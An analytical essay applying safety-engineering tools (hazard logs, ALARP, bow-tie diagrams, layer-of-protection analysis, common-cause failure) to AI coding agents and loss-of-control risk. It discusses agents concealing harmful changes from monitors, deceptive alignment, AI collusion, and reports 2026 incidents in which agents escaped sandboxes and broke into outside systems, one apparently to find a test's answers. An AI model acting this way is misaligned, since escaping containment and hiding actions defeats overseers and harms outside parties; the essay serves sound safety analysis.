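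England's health service divides this kind of work between the makers of health software, who follow a standard called DCB0129, and the hospitals and other organisations that use it, who follow DCB0160. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, both standards are compulsory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and each side has to assess the risks for itself. (The NHS, in *Clinical Risk Management*, asked manufacturers and users how to improve both standards, with a deadline of 11 September 2026.)

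The division would suit a software company that builds its agent on another developer's model. The developer knows how it trained the model, and the company knows what the sandbox can reach. Some hazards will not clearly belong to either. The Ministry of Defence addresses this by requiring a project that finds another project's hazard to pass it on and record that it did so.

### An entry for the coding agent

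The software company might write the following entry for its agent, with invented details. In ISO/IEC's terms, "acts outside its authorised scope" is a hazardous event, but a log would normally list it as a hazard.

| Field | Entry | Can the company fill it in honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | H-07, for version 12 of the agent | Yes |
| Hazard | The agent acts outside its authorised scope: it reads, runs or changes something that its task or permissions do not cover | Yes |
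| Causes | A vague instruction from an engineer; an outsider's instruction hidden in a bug report; a gap in the sandbox; an aim of the agent's own | In part, since the list may be incomplete |
| Consequences | Leaked customer data; a harmful release; an intrusion into another company's servers; weakened monitoring | In part, for the same reason |
| Initial risk | Severity: major. Probability: unknown | Severity only, as an estimate |
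| Controls and owners | Sandbox (infrastructure lead); list of permitted outside servers (nobody); review by a second copy of the model (lead developer); human approval of sensitive changes (lead developer); monitor and suspension (security lead); restoring yesterday's version (release manager) | Yes |
| Planned control | Hold each night's release until someone has dealt with every alert (release manager) | Yes |
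| Evidence | Engineers planted 40 out-of-scope actions in a copy of the command log, and the monitor flagged 37 | Yes, as a record of that test |
| Residual risk | Severity: major. Probability: unknown, presumably lower | Severity only, as an estimate |
| Risk owner | Head of engineering | Yes |
| Status | Open | Yes |
| Closure criteria | Every control has an owner and has passed its test on the current version; the head of engineering has accepted the residual risk in writing | For the controls, but not for every cause |

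The most useful word in the table is probably "nobody", because the log will keep showing that no one is in charge of the list of outside servers until the company assigns someone.

The probability fields are the hardest to fill in. The monitor missed three of the 40 planted actions, or 7.5 per cent. That is not a reliable estimate of its chance of missing a real one, because the engineers planted only actions they could think of and did not try to hide them from the monitor.

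Military engineers can partly avoid this problem. The Ministry of Defence splits a hazard's probability into a random element, such as a relay wearing out, and a systematic element, such as a software error that recurs whenever the same conditions do. Under its template, engineers have to predict a probability only for the random element. For the systematic element, they follow design rules that depend on the "safety integrity level" the system has to reach.

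The coding agent has no parts that wear out. It may behave differently on two runs of the same task, but its mistakes come from its training and instructions, so they are mostly systematic. The engineers could therefore leave the number out if they had design rules to follow instead, but no industry has agreed on such rules for language models. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in the capability and safety levels that AI developers have set for themselves under voluntary commitments, and would like industry standards for the hazards those levels cover.

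The company can also write closure criteria for only some causes. It can close "a vague instruction" once every task has a written scope and the agent's tools enforce that scope. No test the company could run would justify closing "an aim of the agent's own". It should probably leave that cause open, with a date for the next review, and let the head of engineering decide whether to run the agent anyway.

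### The risk matrix and ALARP

Most logs rate risk with a matrix. In Cassandra, the user lists the severities, the probabilities and the risk classes, and then picks a class for each cell. Until someone does so, every cell reads "Unrated". The software company's matrix might look like this:

| | Minor: hours of repair | Major: a leak of customer data | Catastrophic: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely:** every year | B | A | A |
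| **Possible:** once in ten years | C | B | A |
| **Remote:** once in a thousand years | C | C | B |

Class A means the company must not run the agent. Class B means it may run the agent with the head of engineering's written acceptance, and class C means it needs no special approval. Entry H-07 has major severity, which puts it in the middle column of the matrix, but its probability is unknown. That column contains an A, a B and a C, so the matrix doesn't determine which class applies.

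When a risk is classed as tolerable, the British duty to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) still applies. If a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *S* by Δ*p*, its benefit is Δ*p* × *S*. The owner must adopt the measure unless *C* is grossly disproportionate to that benefit.

Suppose a data leak would cost customers and the company £10 million, and holding the nightly release would lower the yearly chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The benefit is £100,000 a year, so if the delays cost £50,000, the company has to hold the release. Paying engineers to read every line might cost £2 million a year and lower the chance by another half a percentage point, which is worth £50,000. The cost is 40 times the benefit, so the company can reasonably decline. It records its reasoning in the log, where an auditor can dispute it.

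### When the harm is extinction

Feakins and colleagues point out a difficulty with this arithmetic. If there is even a negligible chance that deploying a model leads to human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite and outweighs everything else. They answer with ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), which lets the risk owner stop reducing the risk at some point and deploy the system anyway.

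This doesn't work if the severity *S* is infinite, because Δ*p* × *S* is then infinite for any reduction in probability, however small, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The owner would have to keep adding measures forever. Refusing to deploy the agent wouldn't necessarily help. It might have found a flaw in some critical system, so shelving it also carries a tiny chance of catastrophe. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so the owner can't use expected loss to choose between them.

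We can put a finite value on the loss from extinction. If we value each of 8 billion lives at £2 million, a figure assumed for illustration, the loss is £16,000 trillion, and including future generations could make it far larger. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth £16 billion, and one that lowers it by one in a billion would be worth £16 million. This makes it possible to apply ALARP, but the result depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand. An owner who wants to stop adding safety measures early can pick the smaller number, and an auditor would struggle to prove them wrong.

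ALARP can't settle when to stop adding measures, but it is more helpful for choosing between them. If holding the release removes twice as much risk per pound as a second monitor, it is the better purchase whatever value anyone puts on extinction, because *S* is the same for both. ALARP also requires owners to explain why they rejected a measure.

A risk matrix avoids infinite values by capping severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European AI law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm. A matrix whose top category starts there puts 60 deaths and the death of everyone in the same severity category. At the lower end, Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

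Hazards also differ in who may accept the risk. The head of engineering can accept the risk of a data leak on the company's behalf, within the law, but nobody has given an engineer the authority to accept a risk on behalf of everyone alive. Feakins and colleagues think that regulators and users should help decide how much residual risk is tolerable. That seems a minimum for harms on this scale, since the company pays for each precaution while almost all of the harm would fall on other people.

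### System cards compared with a log

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are already well placed in some ways to keep hazard logs. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, write about their safety concerns and publish system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and the measures against them. This work would supply much of a log's content, but it is less clear that it would supply an owner for each hazard, criteria for closing it and a record that connects one version to the next.

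OpenAI commits to writing a Safety and Security Model Report for each model its framework covers, and publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch. It also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is a good idea, and the Ministry of Defence's template has no field for them.

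The framework is much vaguer about owners. It makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Ireland, responsible for complying with the law, and gives the Irish company's board oversight of the risks for EU purposes, but it doesn't require a named owner for each safeguard. OpenAI comes closest to closing an entry when it decides that a model's residual risk is acceptable, after reviewing four broad categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Entry H-07 would be a small part of "loss of control", which also covers every other way a model might escape its developer's direction.

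In the framework, OpenAI also does not commit to reporting what became of the risks in an earlier report. It promises a public changelog, but only for the framework itself.

The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the live log from a "Hazard Log Report", a snapshot of the log on a given date, which is what a system card resembles. OpenAI may well keep something like a live log internally, since its incident procedure includes finding root causes and, if needed, a retrospective that deals with unfinished actions. But its published commitments would not let an outsider follow one hazard from model to model, as a military safety auditor can by inspecting the log. Feakins and colleagues are right that system cards provide raw material for a hazard log, but a collection of them still falls some way short of one.

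### How a log becomes paperwork

A log with all the right fields can still be useless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

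BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the review's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and missed the key dangers. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified".

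The work contained many errors, but those labels were correct, and anyone who read them could see that the job was unfinished. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. It found that this assumption had turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

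Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about a rare combination of a leak and a hot pipe. The software company could make the same mistake much faster, because after 5,000 merges without an incident, someone will want to mark "an aim of the agent's own" as "not considered credible". An agent waiting for a rare opportunity would also have produced 5,000 harmless merges.

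The review called this kind of work "paper safety". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the review's proposed remedies, including "risk cases" that would be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand. The Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. But the advice to keep such documents home-grown is still good, because an AI tool could now fill in every field of a log within minutes. Such a tool would have removed the "Unclassified" labels from the Nimrod's hazards, which were the clearest sign that something was wrong, without making the aircraft any safer.

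### Keeping a log for a capable model

The Ministry of Defence wants a hazard log started at the earliest stage of a project, when engineers can still design a hazard out. Engineers can't write much of a language model's log that early, because they learn what the model can do only after training it. Even then, they learn only part of what it can do. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, since people may later get more out of the same model with better tools and techniques.

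Such a hazard usually reaches the log after the point when it would have been easiest to remove. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The ability comes from training data too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers. The developer then adds deliberative alignment, a method that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it replies. But training on ratings can also make a model flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that side effect. In a log, the flattery would need its own entry, linked to the control that caused it.

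Each new version of the model puts the old entries in doubt. Suppose the software company has 60 hazards with five controls each and upgrades its agent four times a year. Checking every control for every hazard would take 1,200 checks a year, not counting the work for any new certificate. The links between entries reduce this number. If the hazards share 20 controls, the engineers have 80 control tests to run each year, and they can concentrate on the controls that depend on the model. A new model may change how well the monitor works, but it has little effect on restoring the previous day's version of the software.

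OpenAI's rule is looser. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, a serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities can prompt an earlier update. The exemption makes sense for a report on one model, but the software company might keep using that model for another year, and it would have to keep its own log entries current even after OpenAI had moved on to its next release.

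In the military system, other users can read the log but only its administrator can change an entry, which protects the record from careless or self-interested staff. If the software company keeps its log in the same code base as everything else, the agent can edit it. Moving the log somewhere the agent can't write to is easy and obviously worth doing, but the evidence field would still rely on evidence from the agent, including tests the agent wrote and its explanations of its own changes.

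One remedy is to record where each piece of evidence came from and whether the agent could have altered or influenced it. A record of network traffic from equipment outside the sandbox would then count for more than a test report that the agent wrote. This makes the evidence easier to judge, but a sufficiently capable agent could still behave well only when that equipment was recording.

OpenAI's framework indicates when this would become serious by setting out three tiers of loss-of-control risk, which the company describes as largely exploratory. A tier 2 model can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review, so "passed expert review" would no longer be good evidence against entry H-07. At tier 3, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. A company running such a model could still fill in most of the entry, but it could not honestly cite any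 monitoring result as evidence against "an aim of the agent's own".

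## Bow-tie diagrams and the arithmetic of barriers

Engineers draw a bow-tie diagram to show which control acts on which cause of a hazard, and whether it acts before or after things go wrong, because a hazard log only lists the controls. The top event, the moment when people lose control of the hazard, sits at the centre of the diagram. Lines connect it to the threats that could cause it on the left and to its consequences on the right. The analyst draws each control, or barrier, across the line it should block. The analyst can also use each barrier's probability of failure to estimate how often a threat will get past all of them. The diagram works fairly well for AI systems, but the estimate is less reliable because it usually assumes that barriers fail independently.

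The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* traces the method to the oil and gas industry and illustrates it with a fire in a ship's ammunition magazine. The threats include an ignition source and a build-up of heat. The barriers on the left of the diagram include removing ignition sources and checking the compartment regularly. If a fire starts, blow-off plates and a trained fire party limit the damage, and the crew has lifeboats if the ship is lost. The ministry expects comparable safeguards on both sides, so that a project does not rely on prevention alone.

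### A bow-tie for the coding agent

The software company's engineers start by choosing "a harmful change enters the main branch" as the top event, which leaves room for barriers before and after it. An earlier event, such as "the agent writes a harmful change", would include many changes that never get any further. The company could do little after a later one, such as "customer data leaks".

Next they draw the threats: a mistake by the agent, an instruction hidden in a bug report, and a goal of the agent's own. The path from each threat crosses the same three barriers, which are the tests, the review by a second copy of the model and, for sensitive changes, a human engineer's approval. The left side of the diagram therefore shows nine barriers, although the company has only three.

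The sandbox belongs on a different bow-tie, for break-ins to other companies' systems. It is not a barrier on this one because the malicious bug report and the main branch are both already inside the company.

The engineers then turn to the right side:

| Consequence | Barriers after the merge |
|---|---|
| Customers' data leaks | None, until the company starts holding releases |
| The service goes down | Restoring yesterday's version |
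| Later harmful changes get past a weakened monitor | Restoring yesterday's version, if someone notices |

The table omits suspending the agent because that prevents its next change but doesn't undo the one already merged. Restoring yesterday's version removes the faulty code but cannot retrieve leaked data. The hazard log lists holding the nightly release as one control among several, but the bow-tie shows that it would be the only barrier between a harmful merge and a data leak, which is a good reason to introduce it first.

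Koessler and Schuett describe fuller versions of the method, in which analysts also add escalation factors, the conditions that weaken a barrier. For this company, one is a model upgrade that leaves the monitor out of date, and another is a week with so many changes that the approving engineer only skims them. Each escalation factor gets its own control, such as retesting the monitor after every upgrade.

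Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties to AI companies because the diagrams are quick to draw and focus on controls. They warn that the method tends to record what people already know, and that it treats each path as a simple chain, ignoring interactions between causes, consequences and controls. According to the Ministry of Defence, the method also provides no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient.

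### Which safeguards count as barriers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the process industries, supplies part of that judgement. Analysts take one path through the bow-tie and decide which of its safeguards to credit in a calculation. Safeguards that qualify are called independent protection layers, but many do not qualify. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, the documentation for a risk software product, lists four requirements from IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants. A layer must be independent (it works whatever caused the threat and whether or not the other layers have failed), specific (it acts against this particular event), dependable (it rarely fails when needed) and auditable (someone can check that it meets the other three requirements).

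The company's barriers do poorly on independence. The agent writes many of the tests, and the reviewer is the same model as the agent. Human approval is more independent, but it covers only the sensitive areas. If the agent drops the check that a customer owns the support ticket they are opening, no person has to look at the change before it merges.

Analysts also have to avoid counting one barrier several times. The monitor, the engineer on call and the hold on the release form a single barrier, because the monitor has to flag the change, the engineer has to understand the alert, and the release has to stop. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful changes, the engineer misjudges 10 per cent of the alerts, and the hold fails 1 per cent of the time, the barrier fails about 20 per cent of the time. An analyst who treated them as three separate barriers would multiply the three figures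 and get 0.01 per cent.

Bow-ties for advanced AI often include safeguards that would not qualify as barriers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a bow-tie with the top event "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". Its preventive barriers include red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and interpretability tools, which help researchers see inside a model. Both can reveal a problem, but neither stops anything until someone acts on the finding. The barrier would be a rule that the company withdraws a model after certain findings, and its reliability would depend on whether the company follows the rule when a release is due.

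### Multiplying the failures

Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The analyst multiplies these together with the frequency of the threat:

*frequency of the top event = frequency of the threat × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃*

*Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), a set of training slides, gives an example in which the threat occurs 2.5 times a year. The first layer of protection divides that rate by ten and the second by 100, which leaves 0.0025 events a year, or one every 400 years. The analyst then compares the result with the level of risk the company has decided to tolerate.

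Suppose a threat to the main branch arises once in ten years (0.1 a year), and three barriers each fail once in 100 demands. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year, or one harmful merge every ten million years. No software company could measure a rate this low by observing its own system. The figure comes entirely from the multiplication, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently of one another.

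The threat frequency also needs care when a person is behind the threat, because a person, unlike a corroding pipe, can try again and learn from failure. An outsider who plants 1,000 malicious bug reports a year makes 1,000 demands on the barriers, and with the same PFDs the expected rate rises to one harmful merge every 1,000 years. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker can use what they learned from 100 failed attempts in the 101st, so a model that treats the attempts as unrelated will underestimate the chance of eventual success.

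### When barriers fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several barriers for one shared reason. Reliability engineers often represent it with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them at once. The rest of the failures remain independent. For three barriers with the same PFD, *p*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

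*βp + ((1 − β)p)³*

With *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009³, or just over 0.001. Multiplying by the threat frequency of 0.1 gives about 10⁻⁴ a year, or one harmful merge every 10,000 years. That is a thousand times the rate calculated for independent barriers, although each barrier is as reliable as before.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so further barriers of the same kind would reduce it very little. With two barriers the risk would be 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The third lowers this by about 7 per cent, and a fourth would make no noticeable difference. Halving β halves the risk, so the company would do better to make its existing barriers less alike than to add another review by the same model.

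For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. They have no comparable records for an AI agent and its reviewers, and one tenth may be far too low. If the agent drops a check because of an error about how tickets work, a second copy of the same model could easily make the same error. If β is 1, the three barriers give no more protection than one.

An agent that hides its actions can also make barriers fail together. Suppose the agent tries to conceal one in every 100 harmful changes. Each of the three barriers fails once in 100 times against an ordinary harmful change, but half the time against one the agent has tried to conceal. Each barrier then fails about 1.5 per cent of the time overall, and multiplying the three rates gives about a 3 in a million chance that all three fail. The real chance is about 1 in 800, nearly 400 times higher, and concealed changes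 account for almost all of it. Engineers who test the barriers only with ordinary mistakes would not detect the problem.

Shared causes can also be organisational. The drift that Carlucci and colleagues described is an example, because in their model a single function sets policies and permissions, and it shapes the developer's work, the agent's limits, the merge decision and the monitoring.

A barrier may appear on both sides of the same diagram. Koessler and Schuett describe a bow-tie for a model that copies itself during or after training. Access barriers are meant to prevent the copying, and physical access controls appear again among the measures for limiting its consequences. If the model got past the access controls to copy itself, the company has little reason to expect them to work the second time.

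In slides on human operators, the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of the British safety regulator, has already warned that significant dependent failure violates LOPA's assumptions and that the method is not well suited to complex systems.

### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in June, applies this arithmetic on a much larger scale. Its top event is the loss of human control over an advanced AI that can act strategically on its own. Its six threats are runaway self-improvement, power seeking, deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' aims), values that people can no longer correct, subverted shutdown mechanisms, and malicious misuse.

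The study gives each threat a probability of arising by 2070 and two or three preventive barriers, each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. For deceptive alignment, the best guesses are a 20 per cent chance that the threat arises and barriers that fail 60, 50 and 45 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives a 2.7 per cent chance of losing control by this path, and the study adds up the probabilities for all six paths. To represent uncertainty, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 1,000 times with every input drawn at random from a range around its best guess. The median result is a 12.8 per cent chance of losing control, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent.

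That interval is far too narrow. The study compares it with an expert survey that gave 10 to 80 per cent for superintelligent systems, and concludes that the narrower interval indicates robustness. But the interval is narrow because the study samples each input independently, so in any one run the high and low guesses largely cancel. An expert who is too hopeful about interpretability is probably too hopeful about alignment training as well, so the errors add up.

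Repeated barriers make this worse. The 17 places for preventive barriers hold only 11 different barriers. "Scalable alignment techniques", methods for keeping very capable models on task, appears on three paths as three separate inputs, so the same techniques can be strong on one path and weak on another in the same run.

In the study's sensitivity analysis, moving all six threat probabilities together to the ends of their ranges, with the barriers unchanged, gives results from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. If every input, including the barriers, rose and fell together, the study's formula and ranges would give a 90 per cent interval of about 6 to 23 per cent. The right interval for these inputs is probably between that and the published one, but it would still not account for the possibility that the ranges are wrong.

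Dependence between barriers also changes the central estimate. With the best-guess values, the six paths add up to 12.4 per cent. If the barriers on each path overlapped in their failures as much as possible, only the strongest barrier on each path would matter, and the total would be about 38 per cent. This is a threefold increase, compared with a thousandfold increase for the company's three barriers, because a barrier that fails half the time adds little protection even when it is independent. People would most like to rely on calculations that start with very reliable barriers, but common causes raise those estimates the most.

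Correcting other errors would lower the estimate. The study adds the threats' probabilities as though no two threats could occur together, but a deceptive model that seeks power and blocks its own shutdown would fall under three of them, so the sum counts one catastrophe three times. The 17.9 per cent figure depends on the top of each threat's probability range, and those six values sum to 128 per cent, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events.

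The inputs are also weak. The study puts the PFD of sandboxing at 0.6, partly on the basis of role-playing games in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to talk a person playing a guard into letting him out. According to its table, many other inputs were inferred by the study because the source contained no such figure. The study reports that its final result agrees with expert estimates, but many of the inputs came from the same experts, so the agreement does little to confirm the result.

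The abstract describes the "expected severity" of 1.85, on a scale of 1 to 10, as conditional on the top event, meaning how bad things would be if people did lose control, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. According to the paper's methods, however, the calculation multiplies each consequence's severity by its probability, which already includes the 12.8 per cent chance of the top event. Calculating from the best guesses confirms this, giving about 1.8 with the 12.8 per cent included and about 14 without it. The second result exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds six consequences together.

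So the figure is low mainly because the study rates loss of control as unlikely. Readers can learn very little from it about what would follow if control were lost. Someone who took the abstract literally might conclude that losing control of an advanced AI would be fairly mild, but the study rates its six consequences between 7 and 10.

The study acknowledges that it assumes independent barriers and may therefore underestimate correlated failures. Unlike most estimates of this risk, it also publishes all its inputs, which is why readers can find these problems. But its result is best read as one set of guesses multiplied together, and those guesses are too uncertain to justify the decimal place in 12.8 per cent.

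### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Several of the study's barriers are ways of training a model to behave well. Whether such techniques share causes of failure is partly a technical question. Dung and Mai (2025) tried to answer it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* by comparing seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. In their example, ten techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

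Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor and, with luck, outperforms it. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to solve, and the AIs then learn from the combined result. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals.

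Dung and Mai's table of results comes out as follows:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | People's ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | People's ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
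| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes the model misbehave widely | People's ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | People's ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

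The three techniques easiest to adopt share five of the seven conditions. A company that used all three might believe it had three layers of protection, but a model that learned early to fake good behaviour could get through all of them. The Monte Carlo study similarly assumes independence on its deceptive alignment path when it multiplies the failure probabilities of "corrigibility training", which teaches a model to accept correction, and "scalable alignment techniques".

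Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only condition in the table that clearly defeats both is good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

The table records the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. A shared condition means that two techniques could fail for the same reason, but the table does not give the probability that they will, so nobody can read a value of β from it. The paper is also inconsistent about the techniques it favours. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The text also treats extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI, where the table has a question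 mark. The overlap among the three cheap techniques seems better supported, because they all adjust the same kind of network at the end of the same kind of training, using feedback from a judge who may be wrong.

The analysis also leaves out monitoring and testing. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they differ so much from training methods. For the software company, a sandbox or a held release may therefore add more protection than another round of safety training, even if the training is more reliable on its own.

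### The case against event-based methods

A fault tree works backwards from an event to its causes, an event tree works forwards to its consequences, and a bow-tie roughly joins the two. Carlucci and colleagues set aside all three, partly because a gradual loss of control lacks a clear triggering event, and partly because these methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and so miss dangers that arise from how working parts interact. Carlucci and colleagues also doubted the numbers, partly because tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still too immature to supply the inputs.

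Koessler and Schuett were less consistent. They left out fault trees, event trees and LOPA for the same reasons as FMEA and HAZOP, yet recommended the bow-tie, which they describe as containing both a fault tree and an event tree. Their reasoning seems practical, as they suggest that companies start with a bow-tie because it takes little time, then use STPA for the more complex issues it raises.

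A defender of bow-ties can answer the objection about interactions fairly well. In a bow-tie, a barrier fails whenever it does not stop the event, even if no part has broken. A suspension that comes 15 minutes late is therefore a failure on demand, and analysts can draw it as one. They may need STPA to identify this failure, but a bow-tie is then a good way to show its consequences and the remaining barriers.

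Gradual loss of control is harder to represent in a bow-tie diagram. An analyst could choose a threshold and make crossing it the top event. For the software company, this could be "more changes merge in a day than the engineers could review or undo in a week". People could then monitor the threshold and place barriers on either side of it, such as a limit on daily merges. But the threshold is partly arbitrary, and trouble may build up well below it. If the agent's own tests slowly come to define what reviewers regard as normal, counting merges will not reveal the change. FRAM seems better suited to analysing that kind of gradual change.

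The defender can point to ways of calculating the numbers that do not assume independence. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. The example of the agent that conceals one harmful change in 100 is a very small Bayesian network, with concealment feeding into all three barriers. Touzet and colleagues also describe copulas, mathematical functions that specify how strongly several risks move together, separately from how likely each risk is alone. Where data on AI are missing, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using distributions from comparable phenomena.

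These methods improve on plain multiplication because they require analysts to state what the barriers have in common. But someone still has to supply the figures, including the chance that the agent is concealing something and the chance that each barrier then fails. Experts can guess, and Touzet and colleagues recommend that they follow formal procedures and revise their estimates as evidence arrives. They also warn that people trust precise numbers too much. For the software company, the calculation is probably more useful for comparing two sets of barriers than for deciding whether either is safe enough.

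The company can also make some progress without probabilities. Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. They think today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees about the model itself. But a fixed requirement can apply to the barriers around the model, much as civil aircraft must survive any single fault. The company could require that no single cause can defeat every barrier on a path.

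The coding agent's bow-tie fails this requirement. For an ordinary change, the same model writes the code, writes many of the tests and reviews the result, so one flaw in the model could let a harmful change into the main branch. The company could have engineers write the tests for anything that handles customer data, and use another developer's model as the reviewer. The second model would be less likely to share a mistake specific to the first, though it would not be fully independent, because developers train their models in similar ways.

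## Barriers that the AI system can act on

An ordinary barrier faces heat, pressure, corrosion or human error, none of which searches for a weak point. If the wall around a fuel tank has a small crack at the back, petrol that spills at the front may never reach it. A similar flaw in a barrier around an AI system matters far more if the system can inspect the whole barrier, try every gap and share what it learns.

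In July 2026, AI agents did roughly this at OpenAI during a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers.

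### Investigating an accident by its barriers

Barrier analysis is a method of accident investigation. The investigator names the hazard and whoever or whatever it harmed, and lists every barrier that stood between them or should have. For each barrier, the investigator asks whether it existed, was in use and worked, and if not, why not. A worker may fall because a guard rail broke, because the crew had taken it down for cleaning, or because nobody built one, and each cause needs a different repair. Investigators also record the barriers that worked. If an alarm rang and the accident happened anyway, the fault lies somewhere after the alarm.

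Two other cases from 2026 are worth analysing alongside the July incident. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was meant to be offline. It got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

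| Case | Barrier | In use? | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Sandbox and network limits | Yes | Failed | Agents found flaws that nobody knew about |
| OpenAI, July | Separation between agents | Yes | Failed | Agents shared a login to one internal server |
| OpenAI, July | Safeguards that block dangerous requests | No | None | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability |
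| OpenAI, July | Monitors for misaligned behaviour | No | None | OpenAI did not run them in these evaluations |
| OpenAI, July | Security alerts | Yes | Worked on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Only the third led OpenAI to shut the evaluation down for good |
| Anthropic, from April | Set-up of the evaluations | Yes | Failed | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI, September | Offline training environment | Yes | Failed | Misconfiguration, which the model found |
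| OpenAI, September | Monitors for misaligned behaviour | Yes | Worked within 15 minutes | |
| OpenAI, September | Automatic stop | Expected | Failed | The run carried on, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped |
| OpenAI, September | Manual shutdown | Yes | Worked after about 2.5 hours | |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the blocking safeguards in July, because a company can only find out what a model can do by letting it try. But this left the sandbox to contain a model that was more likely than usual to attack it. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A dangerous-capability test therefore needs stronger containment than ordinary use.

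The same reason does not excuse the missing monitors. OpenAI could have left them running, because a monitor that only watches does not stop a model from showing what it can do. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says the company has acknowledged this gap.

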